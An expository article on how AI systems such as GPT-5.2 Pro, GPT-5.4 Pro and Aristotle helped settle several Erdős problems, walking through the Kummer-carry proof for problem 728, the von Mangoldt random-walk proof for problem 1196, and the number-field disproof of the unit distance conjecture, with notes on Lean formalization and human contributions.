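For any two positive numbers C₁ < C₂, the clarified version requires infinitely many solutions whose gap lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n (with natural logarithms), where a and b are each at least some fixed share of n. The upper limit excludes the trivial solutions with a = n, because their gap equals b, which is at least a fixed share of n and so exceeds C₂ log n once n is large enough. The collection's page, Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, now states this version in Lean and comments that the result appears to answer the question "in the spirit it was intended".

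Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" by AI, after some feedback on the first attempt. He also pointed out that Erdős had misformulated it and that people had only recently reconstructed a sensible version, which helps to explain why nobody had published a solution. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found earlier proofs of supposedly new AI results, searched for an earlier proof of this one and found none.

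ChatGPT wrote much of the text of Sothanaphan's paper. He reports that he rewrote much of it and checked everything by hand, to the standard he would want for his own journal submission. None of the many drafts in his published conversation with ChatGPT is the final text.

### Reducing the problem to carries

The proof looks only at solutions in which a and b are both close to n/2. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that a + b − n = k as required. Write C(r, s) for the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose s things from r. Dividing both sides of the condition by m! × m! × k! turns it into a simpler one:

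C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m).

The example above has m = 5 and k = 2. C(7, 2) is 21 and C(10, 5) is 252, which is 12 × 21.

One number divides another if no prime appears more often in the first number's prime factorization than in the second's. Ernst Kummer proved that a prime p divides C(2m, m) as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written as 12 in base 3. Adding 12 to 12 produces a carry in each of the two places, so 3 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice.

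An upper bound is enough for C(m + k, k), which equals (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divided by k!.

1. Take any power of p. Among k consecutive numbers, it divides at most one more than it does among 1, 2, …, k.
2. So each power of p contributes at most one factor of p to the product that k! does not cancel.
3. Powers of p that divide none of the numbers m + 1, …, m + k contribute nothing.
4. Therefore p divides C(m + k, k) at most V times, where pⱽ is the highest power of p that divides any single one of those k numbers.

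It is now enough to find an m for which every prime p has at least V carries. The numbers after 5 are 6 and 7, and the condition holds for each prime that divides either of them:

| Prime | Highest power dividing 6 or 7 | 5 + 5 in that base | Carries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2¹ | 101 + 101 = 1010 | 2 |
| 3 | 3¹ | 12 + 12 = 101 | 2 |
| 7 | 7¹ | 5 + 5 = 13 | 1 |

The condition can fail in two ways. If k is 3 instead of 2, the list of neighbours also includes 8, which is 2³, and two carries are no longer enough, so C(8, 3) = 56 does not divide C(10, 5) = 252. Sothanaphan calls such an unusually high power a spike. The condition can also fail because there are too few carries. For m = 4 and k = 2, the prime 3 divides the neighbour 6, but 4 is 11 in base 3, and 11 + 11 = 22 has no carries, so C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70.

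### Why the factor k! is needed

Without the factor (a + b − n)!, the problem would require a! × b! to divide n!. The product (m + 1)…(m + k) would then have to divide C(2m, m) rather than k! × C(2m, m). This product is a multiple of k!, which contains nearly k factors of 2. By Kummer's theorem, C(2m, m) has one factor of 2 for every digit 1 in the binary form of m. A typical m has about 0.72 log m such digits, and even a number written entirely in 1s has only about 1.44 log m. So the gap could not be as large as 10 log n, whereas the clarified problem allows C₁ to be arbitrarily large.

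Erdős proved in 1968 that without the extra factorial, the gap is at most some constant times log n for any a and b. The published solutions to that problem also showed that, for a small enough constant c, the product of the c log n numbers after n divides the binomial coefficient C(2n, n) for almost all n.

According to Barreto, GPT-5.2 Pro's first argument dropped the k!. He and Tao had both noticed this, but Barreto said he did not tell the model. He asked only whether the gap could be an arbitrarily large multiple of log n, and the model then found the loss and repaired its argument. Sothanaphan records that some people on the forum mistakenly thought the repair came from a human observation. The repair made the result new, because the first argument would have been close to the 1968 solutions.

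### Primes above 2k

When p is larger than 2k, there are always enough carries. If pʲ divides m + i, where i is one of 1, …, k, then m is i less than a multiple of pʲ, so its last digit in base p is p − i and the j − 1 digits before that are all p − 1. Since i is less than p/2, each of these j digits is more than p/2, and doubling it produces a carry.

For example, take k = 2 and p = 7. The number 47 is 2 less than 7² and is written 65 in base 7. Doubling it gives 163 in base 7, with a carry from each digit.

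This argument fails for smaller primes because i can be larger than p/2, as it was with m = 4 and p = 3, where i = 2 made the last digit only 1.

### Why a suitable m exists

For primes up to 2k, the proof takes a long range of candidates for m and shows that the unsuitable ones are too few to fill it. This proves that a suitable m exists without constructing one.

1. Choose a large number M and let k be c log M, rounded down, where c is between C₁ and C₂. The candidates for m are the M + 1 whole numbers from M to 2M.
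2. For each prime p up to 2k, look at the last L digits of m in base p, with L as large as possible while pᴸ is at most M^0.9. Call a digit large if it is at least p/2. A large digit always produces a carry when m is doubled.
3. About half of all possible digits are large, or a third when p = 3. Let μ be the average number of large digits among the L. By the Chernoff bound, a standard estimate for repeated coin tosses, the share of digit patterns with fewer than μ/2 large digits is at most e^(−μ/8). There are far more candidates than patterns, so nearly the same bound holds for the candidates.
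4. Next, rule out spikes. Let pᴶ be the largest power of p that is at most k. A spike is a neighbour m + i divisible by p^(J+t), where t is 10 log log M, rounded up. For each i, this happens for about one m in every p^(J+t). There are k values of i, and k is less than p^(J+1), so spikes rule out a share of at most about p^(1−t).
5. There are fewer than 2k primes to consider. Adding up both kinds of failure over all of them gives fewer than M + 1 unsuitable candidates once M is large, so at least one m passes every test.
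6. This m has at least μ/2 carries in base p, while V is less than J + t. The first number grows at least as fast as log M/log log M and the second only like log log M. For large M there are therefore enough carries.

The count works because k is far smaller than M. Even the largest of these primes is only about 2c log M, so a candidate has many digits in that base, and very likely enough of them are large.

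Each new M gives a solution with a gap close to c log n, so there are infinitely many.

### What the Lean file contains

The table in Sothanaphan's paper covers fourteen lemmas. These are the main ones, with his technical labels put into words:

| Step in the paper | Where it is in the Lean file |
| --- | --- |
| Kummer's theorem | `padicValNat_choose`, from mathlib |
| p divides C(m + k, k) at most V times | Inside the proof of `lemma_small_primes_good` |
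| Primes above 2k | `lemma_p_gt_2k` |
| Large digits force carries | `lemma_forced_carries_smallp` |
| μ/2 is larger than J + t | `lemma_threshold_weak_uniform` |
| Counting candidates by their remainders | `lemma_residue_interval` |
| The same count as a share of all candidates | `lemma_mod_uniform` |
| The Chernoff bound | `lemma_chernoff_inequality`, `lemma_chernoff_binomial` and two supporting lemmas |
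| Few candidates have a spike | `lemma_spike_count_bound`, then a lemma that adds up the bounds |
| A suitable m exists | `lemma_good_m_exists_any_c` |

A reader who knows Kummer's theorem could guess much of the proof from the lemma names in the right-hand column. AlphaProof's olympiad scripts had no such descriptive names, but AlphaProof searched for its proofs directly in Lean, whereas Aristotle started from a prose argument by GPT-5.2 Pro, which probably influenced the names. A name can still misdescribe its lemma, because the kernel doesn't check what the name means in English, so a translator has to read the statement as well.

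The two versions also divide the proof into lemmas differently. The bound on C(m + k, k) takes a few lines in the reduction above, but it deserves its own lemma in the paper because the whole argument rests on it. The Lean file proves it within the proof of a larger lemma. Sothanaphan calls the Chernoff bound standard and covers it in one line, while the Lean file proves it using several separate lemmas.

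### What the translation left behind

Some of the paper is there only to match the Lean file. Lemma 9, for example, restates the count of candidates as a share, and the prose proof never uses it. Sothanaphan says so in a remark and keeps the lemma because the Lean file relies on it. The lemma helps anyone comparing the paper with the Lean file. For other readers it is an unnecessary step, much like AlphaProof's induction on 12, although here the author has labelled it.

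The arbitrary constants are harder to spot. The proof uses M^0.9 in step 2, but any fixed exponent between 0 and 1 would do. The 10 in 10 log log M could be 2, because the number of primes grows only like log M and the share of candidates lost to spikes would still shrink faster than the number of primes grows. The paper also proves that μ/2 is at least J + t + 3, though the 3 is unnecessary. A reader might spend time looking for the significance of these numbers, but they only need to be large or small enough for the inequalities to hold.

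They do make the proof a poor guide to actual examples. With c = 1 and the constants as given, the inequality between μ/2 and J + t + 3 fails until M has more than a thousand digits, but m = 5 and k = 2 already satisfy the divisibility, as do many other small pairs. The paper's plots are more useful for seeing the phenomenon at an ordinary size. They compare the two sides of the inequality for m between 1,000 and 2,000 and k = 10.

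### A wider range of k and two more problems

Tao noticed on the forum that the argument proves much more than the problem requires. The main constraint comes from step 5, where roughly k primes each rule out a share of about e^(−μ/8). For the largest primes, μ is proportional to log M/log k. The total stays small as long as log k is well below log M/log k, so k can be as large as e^(s√(log M)) for some small constant s. This bound grows faster than any constant multiple of log M. At M = 10¹⁰⁰, log M is about 230, while e^(0.8√(log M)) is about 187,000.

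The proof establishes only that one suitable m exists between M and 2M, but the count also implies that the share of unsuitable candidates in that range tends to zero as M grows.

Sothanaphan combined these two observations in a general theorem. For almost all m, and for every k up to e^(s√(log m)), each prime p divides C(2m, m) at least as many times as it divides C(m + k, k). For primes up to 2k, it divides C(2m, m) more times, by at least a constant times log m/log p. The proof is nearly the same as before, but Sothanaphan lets t grow like √(log M) instead of log log M and counts the leftover carries.

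The surplus solves problem 729, which AI systems had settled separately on 10 January. This problem drops the extra factorial, so the fraction n!/(a! × b!) need not be a whole number. The question is whether the gap can still exceed any given multiple of log n if the only primes in the denominator are below some bound that depends on the multiple but not on n.

With n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k as before, the fraction equals C(2m, m) divided by both C(m + k, k) and k!. The surplus must therefore be at least the number of factors of p in k!, which is at most k/(p − 1). If k is c log m, this bound is c log m/(p − 1), while the surplus is a constant times log m/log p. Since p − 1 grows faster than log p, the surplus is large enough for every prime above a size that depends only on c.

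Problem 401, which AI systems settled on 11 January, is a more precise version of 729. It also requires that each small prime appear at most n times in the denominator. The same examples work because each prime appears in their denominators at most C log n times, for some constant C.

Someone who knew only the three Lean proofs would know that the three theorems were correct and might suspect that they were related. The general theorem shows that all three depend on one fact about carries, and that only problems 729 and 401 need the surplus.

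### Pomerance's earlier method

Carl Pomerance had used much the same approach eleven years earlier. In *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient*, he proved that for each fixed k, m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. His proof also used Kummer's theorem and the fact that the digits of a typical number look random.

Forum users asked Pomerance about the new result, and on 11 January he replied that something similar should follow from his own argument with one additional lemma. That lemma is the bound on C(m + k, k) above. He carried this out in a note dated 27 January, *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (Pomerance, 2026), proving that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for almost all m and every k up to e^(0.8√(log m)).

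The note has the same outline as the translated proof. It treats primes above 2k exactly as the Lean file does, a step Pomerance takes from his 2015 paper. For smaller primes he also shows that few numbers have too few carries and that few have a spike, but he replaces J, t, μ/2 and the superfluous 3 with a single threshold. If m has about D digits in base p, then for almost all m there are more than D/log D carries, and no neighbour is divisible by p more than D/log D times. When D is 1,000, the threshold is about 145, well below the roughly 500 carries of a typical number of that length.

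His proof of the additional lemma is also neater. He sets aside the neighbour with the most factors of p. For each power of p that divides it, the remaining neighbours include no more multiples of that power than the numbers 1 to k do, so k! cancels all their factors of p.

Pomerance's constants were better at first, but Sothanaphan later matched them in an appendix that ChatGPT drafted and he edited and checked. The improvement comes from counting more carries. The Lean proof counts only those from large digits, but a digit just below p/2 also produces a carry if it receives one from the digit to its right. In base 3, only one of the three digits, 2, is large, but about half of the places produce a carry when these extra cases are included. Counting them allows any constant below √(log 2), or about 0.83, to replace 0.8 in the bound on k. Neither Pomerance nor Sothanaphan could prove that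 this is the limit, although Sothanaphan gives a rough argument that it may be.

### Recovered from the file or recognised from known work

The key idea is to choose m so that doubling it gives many carries in every small base, while none of the next k numbers is divisible by an unusually high prime power. A number theorist who knows Kummer's theorem could rebuild the proof from this. Sothanaphan and ChatGPT recovered the idea from the Lean file, and his table lets readers check that they kept to the file's argument.

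GPT-5.2 Pro, however, had written an argument in prose before Aristotle wrote any Lean, so the Lean file was not the only source of the idea, and part of the translation restored what formalization had obscured. Specialists also knew the method. Pomerance recognised it at once and could reach the result from his own paper without decoding the machine's proof. It is unknown whether GPT-5.2 Pro drew on that paper. The resemblance alone doesn't show that it did, because Kummer's theorem is the obvious tool for the divisors of C(2m, m).

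The Lean file contains no motivation for the first step, the choice of n = 2m. The best place to look for one is the 1975 paper that posed the problem, a study of the prime factors of C(2n, n). One of its themes is that small primes divide this number to high powers, so a person who started from that paper would have had a good reason to set b to n/2 and try to turn the question into one about the middle binomial coefficient. Sothanaphan cites the paper but says that his proof uses no specific results from it.

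## Finding the idea in a badly written proof: Erdős problem 1196

The first readers of the proof of problem 1196 had only a long piece of prose by a chatbot, whereas Sothanaphan's source for problem 728 was a Lean file whose lemma names already outlined the argument. On Monday 13 April 2026, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model found a proof in about 80 minutes and spent another 30 writing it up as a paper.

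Price didn't know the problem's history, but he thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, who alerted experts. One of them was Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the conjecture himself. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he calls the raw text "quite poor" and says an expert had to sift through it to work out what it meant. A commenter on the problem's forum page, Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, wrote that AI-written proofs like this one dwell on routine steps and don't stress the original ones.

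Lichtman and Tao shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. They then developed that idea into a general method with Price, Barreto, Boris Alexeev and three others. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026) presents the method in full.

### Primitive sets and the bound of 1.399

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is primitive if no member divides another. Examples include the primes, the numbers from 51 to 100, and the numbers with exactly two prime factors (4, 6, 9, 10, 14 and so on).

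Erdős gave each primitive set a score, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a, with natural logarithms. The set {4, 6} scores about 0.18 + 0.09 = 0.27. In 1935 he proved that all the scores stay below some fixed bound, and he later conjectured that the primes have the highest score, about 1.637. *A proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture* (Lichtman, 2022) gave the first proof of this conjecture, which is problem 164.

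Problem 1196, which Erdős posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966, is about primitive sets of large numbers. The conjecture is that if every member of such a set is at least x, the set's score is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The bound can't be lower than 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose smallest member is 2ᵏ, and the score of that set approaches 1 as k increases.

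Before April 2026, the best upper bound was Lichtman's e^γ × π/4 ≈ 1.399, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant.

### The opening move since 1935

The factor e^γ comes from an argument that goes back to Erdős's 1935 paper. Write P(a) for the largest prime factor of a.

1. Give each member a of the set a family of multiples, namely all the numbers a × m for which m has no prime factor smaller than P(a). The family of 12 consists of the odd multiples of 12, because P(12) = 3.
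2. Suppose some number N is in the families of both a and b. List N's prime factors in increasing order. Then a is the product of the first few, and so is b, which means that one of them divides the other. In a primitive set, the families therefore never overlap.
3. The family of a makes up a share of all whole numbers equal to 1/a times the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes p below P(a). For 12 the share is 1/24. A theorem of Franz Mertens puts the share at about e^(−γ)/(a log P(a)) when P(a) is large. Since P(a) is at most a, the share is at least about e^(−γ)/(a log a) whenever a is large.
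4. The shares add up to at most 1, so the score is at most about e^γ, or 1.78.

This argument uses only one factor of a, its largest prime. Alexeev and colleagues point out that steps 1 to 4 also apply to a wider class of sets, some of which have scores close to 1.78. A proof therefore has to use more information to get below that figure.

Lichtman reached 1.399 by also studying the second-largest prime factor. He wrote on Bloom's forum that he had long wanted to extend this to the k largest prime factors, but that this led to an optimization problem about a k-dimensional integral, which seemed very complicated.

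### A random walk from 12

Erdős's argument can be described as a walk down through the divisors of a number, where each step divides the current number by its largest prime factor. From 12, the walk always goes to 4, then 2, then 1. Nobody seems to have described the argument this way before 2026.

GPT-5.4 Pro's proof uses a different walk, with random steps. From n, the walk moves to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n, where Λ is the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool in the study of primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p (including p itself) and 0 otherwise.

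For n = 12, q can be 2, 4 or 3. The probability of dividing by 2, which gives 6, is log 2/log 12, or about 0.28. Dividing by 4, which gives 3, has the same probability, and dividing by 3, which gives 4, has probability log 3/log 12, or about 0.44. The three probabilities add up to 1 because log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. The same is true for every n, since the logarithms of its prime factors, counted with repetition, add up to log n.

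Continuing to 1 gives five possible routes:

| Route | Probability | Where it meets {4, 6} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 → 6 → 3 → 1 | 0.11 | At 6 |
| 12 → 6 → 2 → 1 | 0.17 | At 6 |
| 12 → 4 → 2 → 1 | 0.22 | At 4 |
| 12 → 4 → 1 | 0.22 | At 4 |
| 12 → 3 → 1 | 0.28 | Nowhere |

No route visits both 4 and 6, because every number on a route divides all the numbers before it, and neither 4 nor 6 divides the other. For the same reason, no route visits more than one member of a primitive set. The chances of visiting its members therefore add up to at most 1, wherever the walk starts. In this example they add up to 0.72.

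### Why the score is at most about 1

The proof releases many such walkers at once. Fractions of a walker are allowed, since only averages matter. Let A be a primitive set whose members all lie between x and some larger number X. (Infinite sets follow by letting X grow.)

1. Release walkers at the numbers from x to X so that exactly 1/(n log n) of them pass through each n. To do this, start at X and work downwards. At each n, count the walkers arriving from larger numbers and add enough new ones to make up the total.
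2. This works only if the arrivals never exceed 1/(n log n). The number arriving from nq is 1/(nq log(nq)) times Λ(q)/log(nq). Adding over all q gives 1/n times the sum of Λ(q)/(q log²(nq)). By another of Mertens's theorems, the sum of Λ(q)/q for q up to y is log y, give or take a bounded amount, so the sum here is close to the integral of 1/(t log²(nt)) from t = 1 upwards. That integral is exactly 1/log n. A more careful estimate confirms that the sum never exceeds it.
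3. The score of A is now the total number of visits to its members. Each walker makes at most one such visit, so the score is at most the number of walkers.
4. Every walker starts at x or above and ends at 1, so each drops below x exactly once. Count them as they land. By the estimate in step 2, restricted to jumps from x or above, at most about 1/(n log x) of them land on a given n below x. The sum of 1/n over all n below x is about log x, so there is about 1 walker in total.

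The error is at most a constant divided by log x. Sothanaphan, working with GPT on a variant of the argument, later showed that the score is at most 1 + γ/log x, plus a smaller error. Given the estimates for step 2, the proof by Alexeev and colleagues takes less than two pages.

A reader who remembers the walk and its probabilities could rebuild most of this. The proof uses primitivity only in step 3. The constant e^γ never appears because the walk visits n about 1/(n log n) times on average, regardless of n's largest prime factor.

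### What people added to the machine's text

Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, credits the AI proofs with the change of walk, "though not quite in the notation and framework presented here". Together with the forum discussion, his account gives a fair idea of who contributed what:

| Part of the argument | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
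| The probabilities Λ(q)/log n | GPT-5.4 Pro's text, where they were prominent |
| A random chain that meets a primitive set at most once | GPT-5.4 Pro's text, in different notation |
| A general method based on Markov chains (random walks whose next step depends only on the current position) | Implicit in GPT-5.4 Pro's text; people developed it |
| The view of Erdős's 1935 argument as an older walk of the same kind | People; Lichtman pointed it out on the forum |
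| An exact version of the weight 1/(n log n), for which arrivals match departures perfectly | Tao conjectured that one exists, George Lowther proved it, and Barreto and Will Sawin independently found a formula |

Tao also explains why it was reasonable to look for a random chain. By a standard duality argument from linear programming, any bound that holds for every primitive set has a proof of this type, using a suitable collection of chains. Before problem 1196 was solved, a mathematician who knew this would have known that such chains existed if the conjecture was true, but would still have had to find them.

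The choice of Λ, the von Mangoldt function, is harder to motivate. GPT-5.4 Pro's text doesn't explain it, and neither does the public record of the model's reasoning, which is only a summary. A commenter who read the summary reported that the model tried random chains early, abandoned them, looked for counterexamples and then returned to random chains, but that the summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function. Another forum user asked the model to audit its own reasoning. The audit didn't identify where the model chose Λ either, and a model's later account of its reasoning would be weak evidence anyway.

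A third user tried to reverse-engineer the choice with the help of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a related model. Suppose the walk divides n by q with probability w(q)/C(n), where C(n) is the total of w over the divisors of n. There is no reason to expect the sum in step 2 to simplify unless C(n) = log n, and that condition determines w. Taking n = 2, 4 and 6 in turn gives w(2) = log 2, w(4) = log 4 − log 2 = log 2, and w(6) = log 6 − log 2 − log 3 = 0. These are the values of the von Mangoldt function Λ. The user called the reasons "rather ad hoc" and could only guess that the original model had found its walk in a similar way, but they give a reason to try Λ before knowing that it works.

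### Problems 164 and 1217

The method also gives a shorter proof of problem 164. Here the walk has to end at the primes, but the original can jump from a prime power straight to 1. For example, it jumps from 8 to 1 with probability 1/3. Alexeev and colleagues add that probability to the move from 8 to 2, and treat other prime powers the same way. They then run the walk backwards, releasing 1/(p log p) walkers at each prime p. The walkers move from each number to one of its multiples, with probabilities chosen so that exactly 1/(n log n) pass through every n. Each walker still meets a primitive set at most once, so no primitive set can score more than the primes.

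GPT-5.4 Pro helped with this proof, but people supplied the walk and suggested the estimates that make it work.

The goal in problem 1217 is the reverse, to find a walk that meets a set often. The numbers up to x have a total score of about log log x. Suppose a set A accounts for a share Δ of this total for arbitrarily large x. The problem is whether A must contain an infinite sequence in which each term divides the next, with about Δ log log x terms up to x, again for arbitrarily large x.

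The answer is yes. An infinite random walk upward from 1 visits a large n with probability close to 1/(n log n), so on average it meets A about Δ log log x times before it passes x. A bound on how much this count varies then shows that, for at least one infinite walk, the count is at least as large as the average for arbitrarily large x. The members of A on that walk form the required sequence. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proof in another run without human help.

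Lean versions followed quickly. The company Math Inc. formalized a version of the proof of problem 1196 with its system Gauss, and Alexeev used OpenAI's Codex to formalize two proofs for problem 164. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that formalized the results on problems 1196, 164 and 1217 from the paper, along with problem 1051 from another paper. Their Lean code for all four problems contains 258 lemmas and theorems. That is a lot compared with a two-page proof, but the count includes the supporting estimates that the short proof uses without proof. The agents began with the human paper, so their success doesn't show that GPT-5.4 Pro's original text would have been clear enough to formalize.

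### Had people missed an easy route?

Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He suggested that the problem was perhaps easier than expected and that there had been some kind of mental block.

The age of the tools supports him. Mertens's estimates and the fact that Λ adds up to log n were standard long before 1935. Random chains were familiar too, though in another field. In 1966, the year of the conjecture, David Lubell used one in a short proof of Sperner's theorem, which limits how many subsets of a finite set can be chosen if none contains another.

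A commenter on Bloom's forum had worried about survivor bias, since people run AI on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes. Arb Research, a research consultancy, then ran GPT-5.4 Pro on problem 1196 ten more times, asking it not to search the internet. On Tao's quick reading, eight runs ended with a claimed proof and the other two with the conclusion that the conjecture was plausible. Almost all used a random chain, and many called this Lubell's method. None highlighted the von Mangoldt walk, although several reached the exact version of the weight by other means.

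So the model's success was probably not a rare accident, and the problem has more than one fairly direct solution. The runs are weaker evidence about how often such attempts succeed in general, because Arb Research chose a problem that the model had already solved. Also, the eight proofs were only read quickly, not fully checked.

The wrong turn is less clear. Tao first wrote on the forum that earlier authors had begun by moving the problem to a continuous setting. Another mathematician objected that Erdős's argument is entirely discrete, and that Lichtman's, which builds on it, seems discrete as well. The objector thought the old approach was, if anything, too discrete, because it divided the whole numbers into separate families, whereas a random walk can spread its weight. Tao then revised his description, writing that earlier proofs had tracked a number's size and its largest prime factor,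 while the new ones track all its prime factors.

Lichtman agreed with this version, which makes "mental block" seem a little harsh. He had already seen that the proof needed more of the prime factors and had tried to add them one at a time, but he lacked a manageable way to use them all together. He described the new proof as cutting a "Gordian knot".

Tao and another contributor disagreed somewhat about how lucky the AI had been. Tao noticed that a very similar walk, which removes one prime at a time, seemed to lead to a weight quite different from 1/(n log n) for numbers with repeated prime factors. In that sense, he wrote, the AI had been "lucky" to find the version that worked. The other contributor replied that it was "not exactly luck", because the sum from step 2 depends only on the size of n, so it is natural for the weight to depend only on size too. The contributor also traced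 the awkward weight of the other walk to the formula that Barreto had found for it, and Tao accepted that a better weight probably exists. The contributor still suspected that GPT-5.4 Pro had needed some luck.

Most of the enthusiasm comes from people with a stake in the result. Tao and Lichtman co-wrote the paper, Alexeev lists OpenAI as his affiliation, and Barreto has said he will join the company. Tao considers the link between prime factors and Markov chains a meaningful contribution beyond this one problem, but he told Scientific American that "the jury is still out on the long-term significance".

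Przemek Chojecki has since used the idea on problem 858, though Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858* records that it took a "messy" exchange with several copies of GPT-5.4 Pro. The method does not currently extend to problem 143, where the question is whether the score stays finite for sets of real numbers in which no multiple of one member comes within 1 of another. These real numbers have no obvious counterpart to the order of divisors, so there is no path for a walk to follow.

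## Rewriting a proof that crosses fields: the unit distance disproof

Problem 1196 was a number theory question, so number theorists could judge its proof. The unit distance problem belongs to discrete geometry, which studies arrangements of points and lines, but its disproof depends on algebraic number theory. A full rewrite therefore needed people from both fields.

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

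Erdős found that a finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Dividing all the coordinates by √65 turns this distance into 1. Each new prime factor that leaves remainder 1 on division by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, so going from 65 = 5 × 13 to 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32. But the distance before rescaling also increases, so the grid has to grow. The best balance gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some positive constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks to 0 very slowly as n grows.

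Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. The best upper bound, which Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved in 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3).

### What OpenAI's model produced

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The company describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* proves that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, but it gives no value for δ.

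The paper's only listed author is OpenAI. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. OpenAI also consulted outside mathematicians, nine of whom wrote a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), with a shorter proof and their separate comments. They report that the model generated the mathematics in one attempt and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The published proof was therefore already easier to read than the raw text for problem 1196.

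### Steps of length 1

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors are complex conjugates, or mirror images, so they have the same length. Their quotient, (3 + 4i)/5, therefore has length 1. As a step in the plane, it goes 3/5 to the right and 4/5 up.

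The new proof uses larger number systems called number fields. A number field contains the rational numbers, some roots of polynomials, such as i or √5, and every number you can get from these by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. Its degree is the number of rational coefficients needed to write each member. The field with i has degree 2, and the field with both i and √5 has degree 4, because its members have the form a + bi + c√5 + di√5. Each field also has its own integers, which are analogous to the whole numbers among the rationals.

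A prime can break into more factors in a larger field. In the Gaussian integers, 101 = (10 + i)(10 − i). With √5 available, it has four factors:

101 = (1 + √5 + i√5)(1 + √5 − i√5)(1 − √5 + i√5)(1 − √5 − i√5)

These form two conjugate pairs, and each pair gives a step of length 1, as 2 + i and 2 − i did. A prime splits completely if it breaks into as many different factors as the degree of the field. In a field of degree 2f that contains i, such a prime gives f conjugate pairs. The numbers of choices for the different pairs multiply, so the number of unit steps can grow exponentially with f.

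### From a field to points in the plane

The integers of these fields lie too close together to use directly as points. For example, √5 − 2 is about 0.236, and its powers, which are also integers of the field, get arbitrarily close to 0.

The remedy is to record each number twice, once unchanged and once with −√5 in place of √5. For example, the second version of √5 − 2 is −√5 − 2, or about −4.236. For any nonzero integer of this field, the lengths of the two versions multiply to at least 1, so they cannot both be tiny. The pairs of versions of these integers form a lattice in four dimensions. Similarly, a field of degree 2f gives f versions of each number and a lattice in 2f dimensions.

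The points in the plane are the first versions of all the lattice points whose f versions all have length at most R. Keith Devlin, in the Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year-old Erdős problem*, calls this set a "shadow" of the higher-dimensional grid.

The proof uses fields made by adding i to a field whose versions are all real. These are CM fields, so if a number's first version has length 1, all its versions do. A unit step from a point whose versions are all shorter than R − 1 therefore stays in the chosen set.

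### The proof in the companion paper

Alon and colleagues give a complete example based on the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 101.

1. **Choose the fields.** The proof needs infinitely many fields of growing degree in which 101 splits completely. They must also have small discriminants. The discriminant measures how thinly a field's integers are spread in the lattice, and in most sequences of fields it grows faster than exponentially with the degree. A construction by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich keeps it to at most r^(2f) for a field of degree 2f, where r = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 = 510,510.
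2. **Split 101.** In a large field, the factors of 101 may not exist as numbers. Ideals take their place. An ideal is a set of the field's integers that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any integer of the field, such as all the multiples of 5. Every nonzero ideal factors into prime ideals in exactly one way, and 101 gives f conjugate pairs of them. Take k factors from each pair, in any mixture of the two. This allows k + 1 choices per pair and (k + 1)^f products in total.
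3. **Turn ideals back into numbers.** Put two ideals in the same class if one is the other multiplied by a single number. The number of classes, called the class number, is at most the discriminant here, so some class contains at least (k + 1)^f / r^(2f) of the products. Compare each product in that class with one fixed member to get a number α, and divide α by its conjugate. The results are all different and have length 1.
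4. **Fix the denominator.** Any number divided by its conjugate has length 1, so the difficulty is to keep the denominators under control. Here 101^(2k) works for all of them, whatever the degree. The lattice therefore consists of the field's integers divided by 101^(2k).
5. **Count.** Take R = 2 and shift the lattice so that at least the average number of its points have all their versions within R − 1. The whole set then has at most Aᶠ points, where A = 36 × 101^(4k). Twice the number of unit pairs is at least (AB)ᶠ, where B = π(k + 1)/(18r³). Choose k large enough to make B greater than 1. The exponent then exceeds 1 by at least log B / log A, which does not depend on f.

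For step 1, Golod and Shafarevich used the group of symmetries of the whole sequence of fields. They showed that such a group is infinite if it has d generators and at most d²/4 relations (equations between the generators). The first six primes give 5 generators and at most 5 relations, and making 101 split adds one more relation. Since 6 is less than 25/4, the group is infinite, so there are infinitely many fields.

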